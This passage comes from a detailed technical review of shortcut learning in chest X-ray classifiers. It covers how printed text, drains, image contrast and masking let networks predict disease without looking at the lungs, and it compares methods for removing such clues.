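The test images were 234 CheXpert X-rays that three radiologists had labelled. Palepu and Beam made two marked versions of this set for each finding. In the Shortcut set, they put that finding's symbol on all the images with the finding and no others. In the Adversarial set, they put it on all the images without the finding and no others. A network that ignores the symbols should score the same on both sets.

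They compared two kinds of training. One was ordinary supervised training on the labels. The other used CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that their outputs match when an X-ray and a report belong together. To classify an X-ray with CLIP, they measured how similar its output was to the average output for 50 reports that mentioned only the finding in question. Finally, they trained each network further on about 2,200 unmarked CheXpert images with labels. The average AUCs were:

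| Network | Unmarked | Shortcut | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, trained without symbols | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

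An AUC of 0.001 means that the supervised network ranked almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one. When a symbol was present, the network's ranking depended on it rather than on the lungs. On unmarked images, the network did as well as the one that had never seen a symbol, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the shortcut. Further training on unmarked images barely weakened it.

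CLIP depended less on the symbols, but its AUC on the Adversarial set was still 0.165, far below chance. It did better than chance on that set only after further training. Palepu and Beam think matching an image to a detailed report gives a model less opportunity to use a shortcut than matching it to a yes-or-no label. But CLIP was also less accurate when no symbols were involved. After further training, the supervised network that had never seen symbols scored 0.867 on unmarked images, compared with 0.812 for its CLIP counterpart.

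The advantage may also not hold for real annotations. The reports did not mention the planted symbols, but radiologists may well write that an examination was portable. Training a network to match images with reports would then directly reward detecting the word "PORTABLE".

A planted mark can also affect a diagnosis other than the one it accompanies. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces a picture of the features it uses to predict each disease. The experimenters printed "CXR-ROOM1" only on CheXpert images of patients with an enlarged heart. The text appeared clearly in the picture for an enlarged heart and faintly in the one for edema. The two conditions often occur together, so the text had become a clue to edema too, though a weaker one. In a hospital, a ward name could similarly affect the predictions for many findings.

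### Skewed training data and a repair

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, created shortcuts by choosing the training patients instead of editing their images. Their main dataset covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, and the task was to detect heart failure. A trait such as being older than 63 corresponded perfectly to the diagnosis in the skewed training data but was unrelated to it in the test data.

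They ran the same experiment on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with pneumonia as the diagnosis. When the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in training, the AUC on balanced test data was 0.53 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 for CheXpert. With unskewed training data of similar size, it was 0.78 and 0.82. Networks trained to detect sex had an AUC of 1.00 on both datasets, which makes sex an easy shortcut.

Jabbour and colleagues also measured how well a network's score for the disease predicted the trait. In the main dataset, one network trained to detect heart failure had mostly learned to detect sex. Its score separated women from men with an AUC of 0.92, but separated patients with heart failure from the others with an AUC of only 0.59.

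The exception was the pacemaker, the only visible object among the traits studied. Networks could detect pacemakers with an AUC of 0.97, but skewing the training data towards patients who had one didn't make the heart failure network significantly worse. Only about 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so the result is too uncertain to show that networks don't rely on such objects.

The repair that Jabbour and colleagues propose divides the network into an encoder, which turns the image into 1,024 numbers, and a last layer, which weights those numbers to produce a probability. It has three steps:

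1. Pretrain the whole network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and then on a related diagnosis (here pneumonia) in data where the trait does not predict that diagnosis.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that further training cannot change it.
3. Replace the last layer and train only the new one on the skewed heart failure data.

The encoder has little reason to develop features for the trait in the first step and no opportunity to do so afterwards. The last layer can only reweight existing features. Because the first step already teaches the network about chest X-rays, the right comparison is with a network that had also pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but was free to change all its layers on the skewed data. The AUCs for heart failure were:

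| Trait linked to heart failure in training | No chest X-ray pretraining | Pretraining, all layers retrained | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from the steps after the general pretraining for age and body mass index, and from the pretraining itself for the other three traits. Much of the sex shortcut remained after the repair, as the network's heart failure score still separated women from men with an AUC of 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

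Choosing different patients for each training set changes more than the trait, because the patients differ in other ways too. Jabbour and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut in the same images, using a slight blur. Images of patients with heart failure got one strength of blur and the rest got another. The researchers tried three pairs of strengths, which varied in how easily a network could tell them apart:

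| Difference in blur | AUC for detecting it | Heart failure AUC, all layers retrained | Heart failure AUC, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to detect | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Easy to detect | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When blur was not linked to diagnosis, the AUC was 0.82. All three shortcuts predicted heart failure perfectly in training, but the pretrained network relied on only the two that were easier to detect. A perfect correlation is therefore not enough to make a network use a shortcut. Printed text is likely to be much easier to detect than a slight blur, so networks may be more likely to rely on it. The result also suggests that shortcuts can arise from image processing that a human reader would not notice.

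The repair depends on the related diagnosis being free of the same shortcut. When Jabbour and colleagues linked pneumonia to the blur as well, the repair still worked if the link was weak, but if it was strong, the repair did little better than ordinary training for the two easier blurs. This is a serious limitation for portable images, because at a hospital where bedside patients are more likely to have both pneumonia and heart failure, pretraining on pneumonia would teach the encoder to detect the same marks unless someone balanced the data first.

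More recent methods try to separate the disease from the trait inside the network. They reserve some of the network's internal features for the disease and others for the trait, and penalize overlapping information between the two sets. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several of these methods on tasks that included detecting pleural effusion in CheXpert, with sex as the shortcut. Using such a method together with repeated sampling of rare combinations of disease and trait gave the best results, better than the sampling alone. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' repair, these methods require a record of the trait for each training image, so they work only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

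### How planted marks differ from real ones

Planted marks usually predict the disease more reliably than real ones do. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols were probably more strongly linked to the labels than marks in a typical dataset. Sorting images by the mark alone gives an AUC of 0.86 for one of their symbols and 1 for Jabbour and colleagues' traits, which were perfectly linked to the labels. In real images, sorting by department within Mount Sinai gave an AUC of about 0.51 for pneumonia, and sorting by scanner maker in PadChest gave 0.73 for pneumothorax. The AUC reached 0.86 only when Zech and colleagues pooled two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates. A planted symbol may therefore be a fair model of carelessly combined datasets, but it exaggerates the likely problem within one hospital.

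This matters because a network's reliance on a shortcut varies with the strength of the link, as Müller and Berens found in their comparison. *ICON decomposition* (2026) shows the same for skin images, in a controlled experiment that added the image of a microscope lens to a chosen percentage of the melanoma cases. The higher the percentage, the more the network relied on the lens. Experimenters who test only a nearly perfect link therefore can't scale down their result to estimate the effect of a weaker one.

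Planted marks are also more uniform than real ones. Palepu and Beam used the same symbol for a finding every time, while a real annotation may read "PORTABLE", "MICU" or "prt rr slot 11", in different fonts and positions, and many portable images have no such text. Real marks also come with other clues, which planted symbols lack. Portable images tend to show an AP view, a patient lying down and several tubes, so a network could recognise a bedside patient without the word. Removing the word might then change the network's output very little, even if the network relied heavily on the patient being at the bedside.

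These experiments show that ordinary training can make a network depend on a mark, even to the point of ignoring the lungs, but they can't establish how much the networks now used in hospitals depend on real text.

One compromise is to use real marks and control only how often they occur with the disease. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does this with chest drains. The experimenters selected CheXpert images so that three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other patients had none. Sorting by drain alone would then give an AUC of 0.75. The drains look as varied as they do in practice, but the images have to be labelled for drains first. Here a network supplied the labels, and the experimenters discarded every image whose label was uncertain.

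### Chest drains, a mark left by treatment

A chest drain, like a portable mark, results from a medical decision about a sick patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80% of them.

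The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflected cases already treated with a drain, but untreated cases are far more dangerous.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found a similar gap with networks trained on CheXpert, and it barely shrank with more training data. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap went from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert images and from 0.17 to 0.16 on NIH images.

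Differences between patients with and without drains could bias these results in either direction. Doctors tend to use drains for larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, but a working drain also makes a pneumothorax smaller. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), classifiers gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains even among patients without a pneumothorax. A more visible pneumothorax cannot explain this, but other traces of a recent one might. Removing the drain from the image is the direct test, and researchers have since done this with image generators.

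Newer kinds of network still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six published networks trained on images and reports. They gave each network an X-ray and two short phrases, one naming pneumothorax and one stating that there were no findings, and took the closer match as its answer. Five of the six did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of how well a network finds rare cases, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not reassuring, because its AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

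In 2026, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for one of the six, MedCLIP, after training a simple classifier on its output. The AUC was 0.840 for NIH images with drains and 0.812 for those without. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had compared pneumothorax cases with images that had no drain, so a network that detected the drain could rank the treated cases correctly. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain. Every image in their drain group was therefore supposed to have a drain, and detecting it would not help. A network could rely heavily on the shortcut and still show a small gap. The same doubt applies to Sourget and colleagues' larger gaps, because they too labelled drains in the images without pneumothorax.

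Comparing the pooled AUC with the separate ones would be more informative, but the pooled AUC was 0.839, almost the same as for the images with drains. The classifier may have made little use of the drains, or there may have been little to gain from them, since the labels put drains in 63% of the pneumothorax cases and 46% of the other images, and sorting by those labels would give an AUC of only 0.59. The drain labels for the images without pneumothorax came from a network and contained errors. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none.

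## Why covering the text does not remove the signal

A network can use a printed word on an X-ray to predict disease without using the lungs. Covering the word can fail to remove this shortcut in three ways. The mask may appear more often on portable images and so replace the word as a clue. The person or software placing the masks may miss some of the text. And even if all the text is covered and the masking is uniform across images, the exposure, the contrast, the patient's posture and the tubes still point to a bedside examination.

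### What a mask would have to achieve

A mask succeeds completely if, among patients with the same pathology, the masked image carries no information about how it was taken. In symbols,

P(v | x′, d) = P(v | d)

where x′ is the masked image, v is the acquisition type (portable or upright) and d is the pathology.

The comparison must be among patients with the same pathology because diseased lungs are a clue to the acquisition type. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, 77% of the diseased patients and 27% of the healthy ones had portable images. A network that detected the disease perfectly, and nothing else, could therefore separate portable from upright images with an AUC of 0.70 without using a shortcut. Its AUC for the acquisition type would be 0.5 among the 260 diseased patients alone or the 740 healthy ones alone.

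When the condition holds, a disease classifier's scores have the same distribution for diseased patients imaged in bed as for those imaged standing, and the same is true of healthy patients. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same if a hospital changes which patients it images in bed. Its predicted probabilities would still need adjusting if the overall disease rate changed.

After the text is masked, a network should not be able to tell portable images from others among patients with the same label, but this is hard to check. A label such as "pneumonia" covers mild and severe cases, and severe cases are more often imaged at the bedside, so a network might identify the portable images from severity alone. An AUC above 0.5 therefore suggests that the mask has failed but does not prove it. Masking text also cannot remove every sign of a portable image, because a bedside AP view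 makes the heart look larger and lying flat redistributes blood and fluid. A more realistic aim is to remove the text's contribution without adding a new clue, and to deal with the view separately.

### The mask as a clue

Suppose the hospital in the example prints "PORTABLE" on all 400 portable images and nothing on the 600 upright ones, and someone covers each word with a black box. The boxes are on exactly the images that had the word, so sorting by the box gives the same AUC as sorting by the word, 0.75. The box is probably also easier for a network to detect.

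Real upright images often have some text too. Suppose 95% of the portable images and 20% of the upright ones get a box. Half of all images then have a box, and the disease is still much more common in that half. The box becomes useless as a clue only when every image gets the same box in the same place.

| Portable images with a box | Upright images with a box | Disease rate with a box | Disease rate without a box | AUC from the box alone |
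|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 20% | 40% | 12% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 100% | 26% | (no such images) | 0.50 |

If a fraction p of the portable images and q of the upright ones have a box, the fraction of diseased patients with a box is (200p + 60q)/260 and the fraction of healthy patients with one is (200p + 540q)/740. Putting these into the formula for a single mark, (1 + a − b)/2, gives

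AUC ≈ 0.5 + 0.25 (p − q)

so what matters is the gap between the two rates, not how many boxes there are. The formula covers only whether a box is present. Boxes of different sizes or in different places could be informative even if every image had one.

Masking for privacy tends to be uneven. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues blacked out only apparent identifiers and dates. If one ward's machines print the patient's name on the image and another's do not, the black boxes will identify the ward. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* describes a more extreme case. The team found character-recognition software too unreliable and the header's flag for burned-in text routinely wrong, so they checked every image by eye and put black boxes on only 97.

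In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how much information a mask can reveal. They studied a common test of methods that rate how important each pixel is to a classifier. The test deletes the highest-rated pixels, trains a new network on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good method will rate the object's pixels highest and the test will delete them. The new network can still answer correctly from the side the hole is on.

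They split the information that a masked image x′ carries about the class C into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

M is the mask, which records which pixels are hidden, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the information about the class that the image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class that the mask gives on its own. The third is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If the hidden pixels are filled with a single value that occurs nowhere else in the picture, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

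In the example with boxes only on portable images, I(C; M) is 0.101, using natural logarithms. A network could reduce its average loss by exactly this amount, from 0.573 to 0.472, by using the word "PORTABLE".

The equation suggests two remedies. We can give diseased and healthy patients the same masks, so that the mask is uninformative, or fill the hole with something that resembles its surroundings, so that the mask is hard to find. Rong and colleagues used the second remedy, replacing deleted pixels with noisy estimates instead of a constant.

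Networks can learn to use the mask itself as a signal. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a small demonstration with pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each of which also contained four solid rectangles. One part of the system learned which regions to leave visible, and a classifier identified the digit from the result. The visible regions often included rectangles and left out the digit entirely, yet the classifier was right about 99% of the time because the choice of rectangles encoded the digit. When the experimenters opened an extra window at random in each mask, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Training with these random windows from the start prevented the problem and kept average accuracy above 93%.

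That system could choose its masks, whereas a network given X-rays with covered text could not. But even masks that carry no message can disturb a network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blanking out a small part of a photograph made convolutional networks, the kind used in most chest X-ray studies, misclassify the image whichever part was blanked out. The networks appeared to rely more on the pattern of blanks than on what remained visible. In Muhumuza and Kalenzi's study, a flat grey patch over corner text similarly drew more of the network's attention to the corner.

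*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking, which changes the network instead of the filling so that the network does not process the masked region. Of the methods compared, layer masking relied least on the mask's shape. The test measured how often the network could still name an object from the hole left by cutting it out of a photograph along its outline. The gain for X-rays is likely to be smaller, because an object's outline in an everyday photograph reveals far more than a rectangle over a ward name.

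### Text that the masking misses

Tools for finding text in medical images are mostly designed to protect privacy, and the best do this very well. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) estimates a final score of 99.81% in a de-identification challenge and reports that its method was limited by burned-in text it failed to remove. Text is especially difficult to handle when the resolution or contrast is low or the letters are partly hidden. Human reviewers also have trouble. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, the date and time on a chest X-ray can be very hard to see, and reviewers may not expect them there.

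Mark detectors also perform worse on images from new sources. *Automatic Label Detection in Chest Radiography Images* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector trained on 317 chest X-rays to find side markers, equipment marks and written labels. It found most of the marks in images from a mixture of public collections and from a Portuguese hospital, but its sensitivity levelled off at about 0.6 on two other collections. It did poorly on faint side markers and on small equipment marks of a kind not in its training images.

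Pedrosa and colleagues added artificial letters and words of varying size, brightness and position to 100 X-rays to find out what makes a mark hard to detect. The detector did worst on text about as bright as its background and on text shorter than 1/32 of the image's height. It did best in the upper corners, where most real marks sit. On the real images, they counted a mark as found if the predicted box covered 40% of it, but a word with 40% of its area hidden may well remain legible. They proposed using the detector to hide marks before training but did not test whether this improves a disease classifier.

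The formula for boxes also applies to missed text. If software removes "PORTABLE" without leaving a trace but misses it on 40% of the portable images, the remaining words alone give an AUC of 0.60. If it misses only 6%, the AUC is about 0.51. Missed text is therefore a modest problem on average, although the network may still be badly wrong about the individual patients whose images keep the word. Flat black boxes would not lower the AUC in this way, because every portable image would have either the box or the word, and a network that learned to detect both would be back at 0.75.

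Privacy tools may also leave some marks in place deliberately. *Anonymizing Radiographs Using an Object Detection Deep Learning Algorithm* describes a detector that removed identifying marks from all 400 test images from its own institution and from 221 of 231 chest X-rays from elsewhere. After further training on 20 of the outside images, it succeeded on 230 of the 231. Users can choose to keep the side markers, and the detector correctly kept 93% of them. Keeping these markers helps radiologists, but DeGrave and colleagues had shown that swapping two side markers can reverse a model's COVID-19 diagnosis.

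### Clues in the rest of the image

Even a perfect text remover would leave the rest of the image unchanged. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) gave one of the first demonstrations early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They resized X-rays from four collections so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central 300-by-300-pixel square, and trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. The square hid most of the lungs, but the AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections.

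The square was the same in every image, so it could not have been the clue. Maguolo and Nanni suspected differences in the images' contrast and proportions. After they evened out the contrast, cropped the images to similar proportions and used a smaller square, the lowest AUC was still 0.92. The corner text remained, so this experiment could not separate the effect of the text from that of other clues outside the lungs.

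They then trained networks to tell the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, and tested whether the networks could tell COVID-19 images from images in a collection not used in training. The AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.68. Networks that had learned to recognise collections would perform this way, and there was little else to learn because most of the lungs were blacked out.

Contrast and sharpness deserve particular suspicion because they affect every pixel, including those in the lungs. They depend on the machine, its settings and the maker's image processing, all of which may differ between the bedside and the X-ray room. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a way to test a dataset for such differences before anyone trains a disease classifier on it:

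1. Take 46,894 chest X-rays without findings from MIMIC-CXR and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Change the contrast, or the sharpness, of one half and train a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image shows disease and the split is random, the network can learn only the change.
3. Check that the network cannot separate COVID-19 cases from other patients in a dataset that should be free of the shortcut. Here, both groups came from the same hospitals in the same months.
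4. Plant the shortcut in that dataset and check that the network now separates the groups almost perfectly.

A network that passes both checks is what Zhang and colleagues call a certified shortcut detective. Across five network designs, the AUC on the clean dataset was between 0.47 and 0.49 for contrast and between 0.49 and 0.56 for sharpness. With the shortcut planted, separation was perfect. They then ran the detectives on four other COVID-19 datasets:

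| Dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, from 11 Spanish hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, from many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In COVIDx, sharpness alone could give a network most of the information it needed for a diagnosis. A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on test images from the same collection and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. One trained on the clean dataset had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison is a good reason to collect images of diseased and healthy patients at the same place and time, since the three datasets curated by medical professionals showed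 little sign of the problem.

The detectives also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones made by RoentGen, a system that generates chest X-rays from a written description. Contrast gave an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 with the labels reversed. Generated texture can therefore look right to a person and still be easy for a network to recognise, which is a concern for anyone who replaces text with generated pixels. Researchers who edited X-rays to find out what a classifier responds to also found that it responded to exposure, which is closely related to contrast.

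In *Is Your De-identified Radiograph Truly De-identified?*, Rouzrokh, Khosravi and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic how much identifying information survives ordinary de-identification. They cleaned the headers of 661,124 hip and pelvis X-rays and covered identifying text with black boxes. They then trained a network to turn each image into 768 numbers that were similar for images of the same patient. In 94% of pairs from new patients, the network correctly judged whether the two images belonged to the same person, even when they showed different views or were taken years apart. The outlines of the bones contributed most to these judgments.

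The 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were true matches. Nearly all possible pairs from a large group are mismatches, so a program that labelled every pair "different patients" would score close to 100%. The images were also not chest X-rays, and the bone outlines in them are real anatomy that no mask should remove. Recognisable patients can still create a shortcut, because one person in intensive care may have dozens of portable images, and a network that recognises the person could predict the same disease each time. Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data stops this from inflating the test result.

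In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict insurance type, a trait with no obvious visible sign. They used images labelled as having no findings and no support devices, all from patients under 65, the age at which Americans generally qualify for public insurance. Their best network distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. With randomly shuffled labels, the AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.51. Predictions from age, sex and race together reached an AUC of at most 0.59, and a network trained only on White patients in MIMIC-CXR still scored 0.70.

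To find where the information was, they divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a grid of nine cells and trained new networks with one cell blacked out, or with all but one blacked out. Each run blacked out the same cells in every image, so the masks themselves could not carry any information. The network design used for this test had an AUC of 0.668 on whole images. Removing a single cell lowered it to between 0.651 and 0.667, while keeping a single cell gave between 0.592 (bottom right) and 0.638 (top left). The signal was spread so widely that covering any one cell removed little of it.

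Chen and colleagues think the remaining signal probably comes from changes that poverty, stress and diet cause in the body over time, but they accept that positioning, exposure or calibration could contribute. These technical causes seem at least as likely to us. The images included both AP and PA views, and the most informative single cell was a corner where many machines print text. Publicly insured patients might also reach the hospital by different routes and so be imaged on different machines. The study shows that insurance type can be predicted from the images, but it does not show that disease classifiers use it.

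### Chest X-rays with the lungs hidden

In *Mask of truth*, the most detailed masking experiment on chest X-rays, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 frontal images from PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by a separate neural network. They made five versions of every image and trained a different set of networks on each version to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung). One version was the full image. Two hid the lungs, by covering either the area inside their outline or a rectangle around them. The other two hid everything outside the outline or the rectangle.

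Networks trained and tested on images with the lungs hidden still did well. Even with the whole rectangle blacked out, which removes most of the chest, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. For effusion, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions.

For effusion, the networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only the lungs were visible. Expanding the visible area from the lungs' outline to the rectangle enclosing them raised the AUC to 0.91.

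These networks may still have used signs of the disease, because an effusion lies around the lung. If the software drew the outline around the air-filled lung, the fluid would have stayed visible in the images without lungs and disappeared from those with only the lungs. Sourget and colleagues suspect that the networks used something close to the lungs' border. An enlarged heart also remains largely visible when only the lungs are covered. Covering the lungs with a rectangle in pneumonia images is the better test, because the rectangle also hides what lies between the lungs.

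The shape of the mask could explain part of the results for networks trained on masked images. The mask's outline shows the size and shape of the lungs, which disease can change. A rectangular mask hides the curves but still shows how tall and wide the lungs are, and a bedside patient who cannot take a full breath has shorter lungs. The rectangle's height might therefore be a clue to both the disease and the acquisition type. Training a network on the masks alone would measure this contribution.

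The networks trained on full images had never seen a mask, so they could not have learned to associate certain masks with certain diseases. The mask's shape might still have helped them, because healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray and blacking them out leaves a dark area shaped like a lung. The lower corners of that area may show whether fluid had displaced the air. The 0.47 is also open to doubt, because an image of two lungs on a black background looks unlike anything in the training data.

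An experiment on photographs of the eye, from the same study, shows how strong the effect of a mask can be. The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors recognise partly by comparing the optic disc with the cup at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on images showing only the disc, then enlarged the visible area slightly in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested and stayed there at every larger size, so a slight difference in mask size was enough to predict the disease perfectly.

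For the chest X-rays, they also measured how closely the network's embedding of each masked image matched its embedding of the full image. An embedding is the list of 1,024 numbers that summarises an image just before the network's final layer. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. They also tested each set of networks on full images from ChestX-ray14.

| Version of the image | Similarity to the full image's embedding | AUC for effusion on ChestX-ray14 after training on this version |
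|---|---|---|
| Full image | (same image) | 0.72 |
| Lungs hidden, outline | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Lungs hidden, rectangle | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Only lungs visible, outline | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Only lungs visible, rectangle | 0.89 | 0.67 |

When the masks followed the outline of the lungs, hiding the lungs changed the network's summary of the image less than hiding everything else did. With rectangular masks, hiding the lungs changed it slightly more. The outline result is consistent with the network relying heavily on what lies outside the lungs, but an image missing only the lungs also keeps more of the original pixels than an image of the lungs alone. Sourget and colleagues warn against reading much into similarities between summaries, because in the eye images they did not match the AUCs.

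The outside test supports the shortcut explanation only in part. Networks trained on images without lungs did poorly on images from the other hospital, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 for the five conditions, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But networks trained only on lungs did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67. The test images were also all complete, so for every network except the one trained on full images, both the hospital and the kind of image were new.

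To see whether a person could diagnose the masked images, the researchers gave 75 of them, 15 from each version, to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions. The resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. So the networks were probably not relying on the signs that radiologists look for. However, only one person read the images, and the researchers had picked them by the networks' scores, not at random. They also did not tell the resident whether each image was AP or PA, and the resident remarked that one diagnosis would depend heavily on this.

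Maps of the pixels that affected the output showed that pacemakers raised the score for an enlarged heart. This clue makes medical sense, although a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart. In images without lungs, the maps often highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. The mapping method covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed, so blank patches can disturb its results just as they can with any other mask.

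The study is strong evidence that a chest X-ray contains much diagnostic information outside the lungs. It is weaker evidence on how much of that information is a shortcut rather than visible disease or the shape of the mask.

### Better ways to remove text

Covering text can sometimes help. *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs*, an article by Murphy in *Health Imaging*, reports on a study of 40,561 arm and hand X-rays. A network trained on the original images detected abnormalities with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers covered the markers with black boxes, the AUC rose to 0.86 and the network's heat maps shifted towards the bone. A network given only the markers scored 0.64, so the markers did carry information. Technologists are required to mark their images, so most of these images would have needed a box. When nearly every image has a box, its presence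 gives a network little information about whether an image is abnormal.

Giving every image the same mask is the simplest way to remove the mask as a clue. The 2020 experiment with a black square and the insurance study both did this, as did Dack and Dai with their corner patches. Enlarging the patches lowered their network's accuracy at identifying the dataset only from 99.28% to 99.15%. In all three cases the mask was not a clue, but other clues remained. The method also hides some anatomy. Text appears in different places on images from different machines, and a patch large enough to cover every possible position may hide the top of a lung, where escaped air collects in a standing patient. The hospital also has to apply the same patches when it uses the network, or the network will receive images unlike those it was trained on.

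Only the difference between the two groups' mask rates matters, so developers could also copy masks from portable images onto upright ones until masks of each size and position are equally common in both groups. This hides less of each image than putting one large patch on all of them. The experiment with handwritten digits suggests that placing masks at random during training can have a similar effect, but that was a toy problem.

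Cropping removes corner text without leaving a patch, but it has much the same limits as covering it. Dack and Dai cropped their images to the lungs, and Maguolo and Nanni cut the top and bottom off theirs, yet the networks in both studies still recognised the source. If software crops tightly around the lungs and then stretches the result to a standard size, the amount of stretching may also show how deeply the patient had breathed in.

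Inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible texture, aims to make the mask impossible to find. A widely used method, the Telea algorithm, starts at the edge of the hole and works inwards. It sets each missing pixel p to a weighted average of the known pixels q around it,

I(p) = Σ w(p, q) I(q) / Σ w(p, q)

where I is brightness and the weight w is larger for pixels that are closer to p. Averaging tends to smooth out the fine grain that real X-rays have, so a network might still be able to locate a large repair. Image generators can produce more realistic grain, although the result for RoentGen suggests that even this may have a recognisable look.

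In *From Redaction to Restoration*, Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind, partly because they expected black boxes to create shortcuts. They printed invented names, addresses and numbers on 29,876 medical images of several types, found the text with a recognition network, blacked it out and filled the gaps with either the Telea algorithm or an image generator. The system found 93.9% of the text it should have removed, and about 15% of what it removed was not text. After the generator ran, the system copied every pixel outside the repaired areas from the original, so the rest of the image did not change.

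The test of whether the repaired images remained useful was too easy to be informative. A network had to identify each image as an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI scan, and it scored at least 0.998 out of 1 with every filling method. Telling an ultrasound from an X-ray does not depend on the pixels under a patient's name. A harder and more relevant test would train a network to find the repairs, or to guess the acquisition type from the repaired images of patients with the same disease.

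AutoQC, the quality-control software that Selby and colleagues released in 2025, comes closer to such a test. It removes text by inpainting, crops unneeded borders, identifies the view and standardises brightness, which reduced the differences between manufacturers' images. On external test images, it removed all annotations from 88.5%, and another 8.9% had none to begin with, so it succeeded on about 97% of the images that had any. In roughly one image in 200, it treated jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs. It cropped 57% of the images, none wrongly.

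Selby and colleagues trained classifiers to tell AP from PA views using three versions of the same images: the originals, images with black boxes over the text, and images with the text inpainted. The classifier trained on the originals became significantly less accurate when the text was removed from the test images, so it had been using the text. The classifiers trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained text. Heat maps showed the least attention to the annotated areas in the classifier trained on inpainted images.

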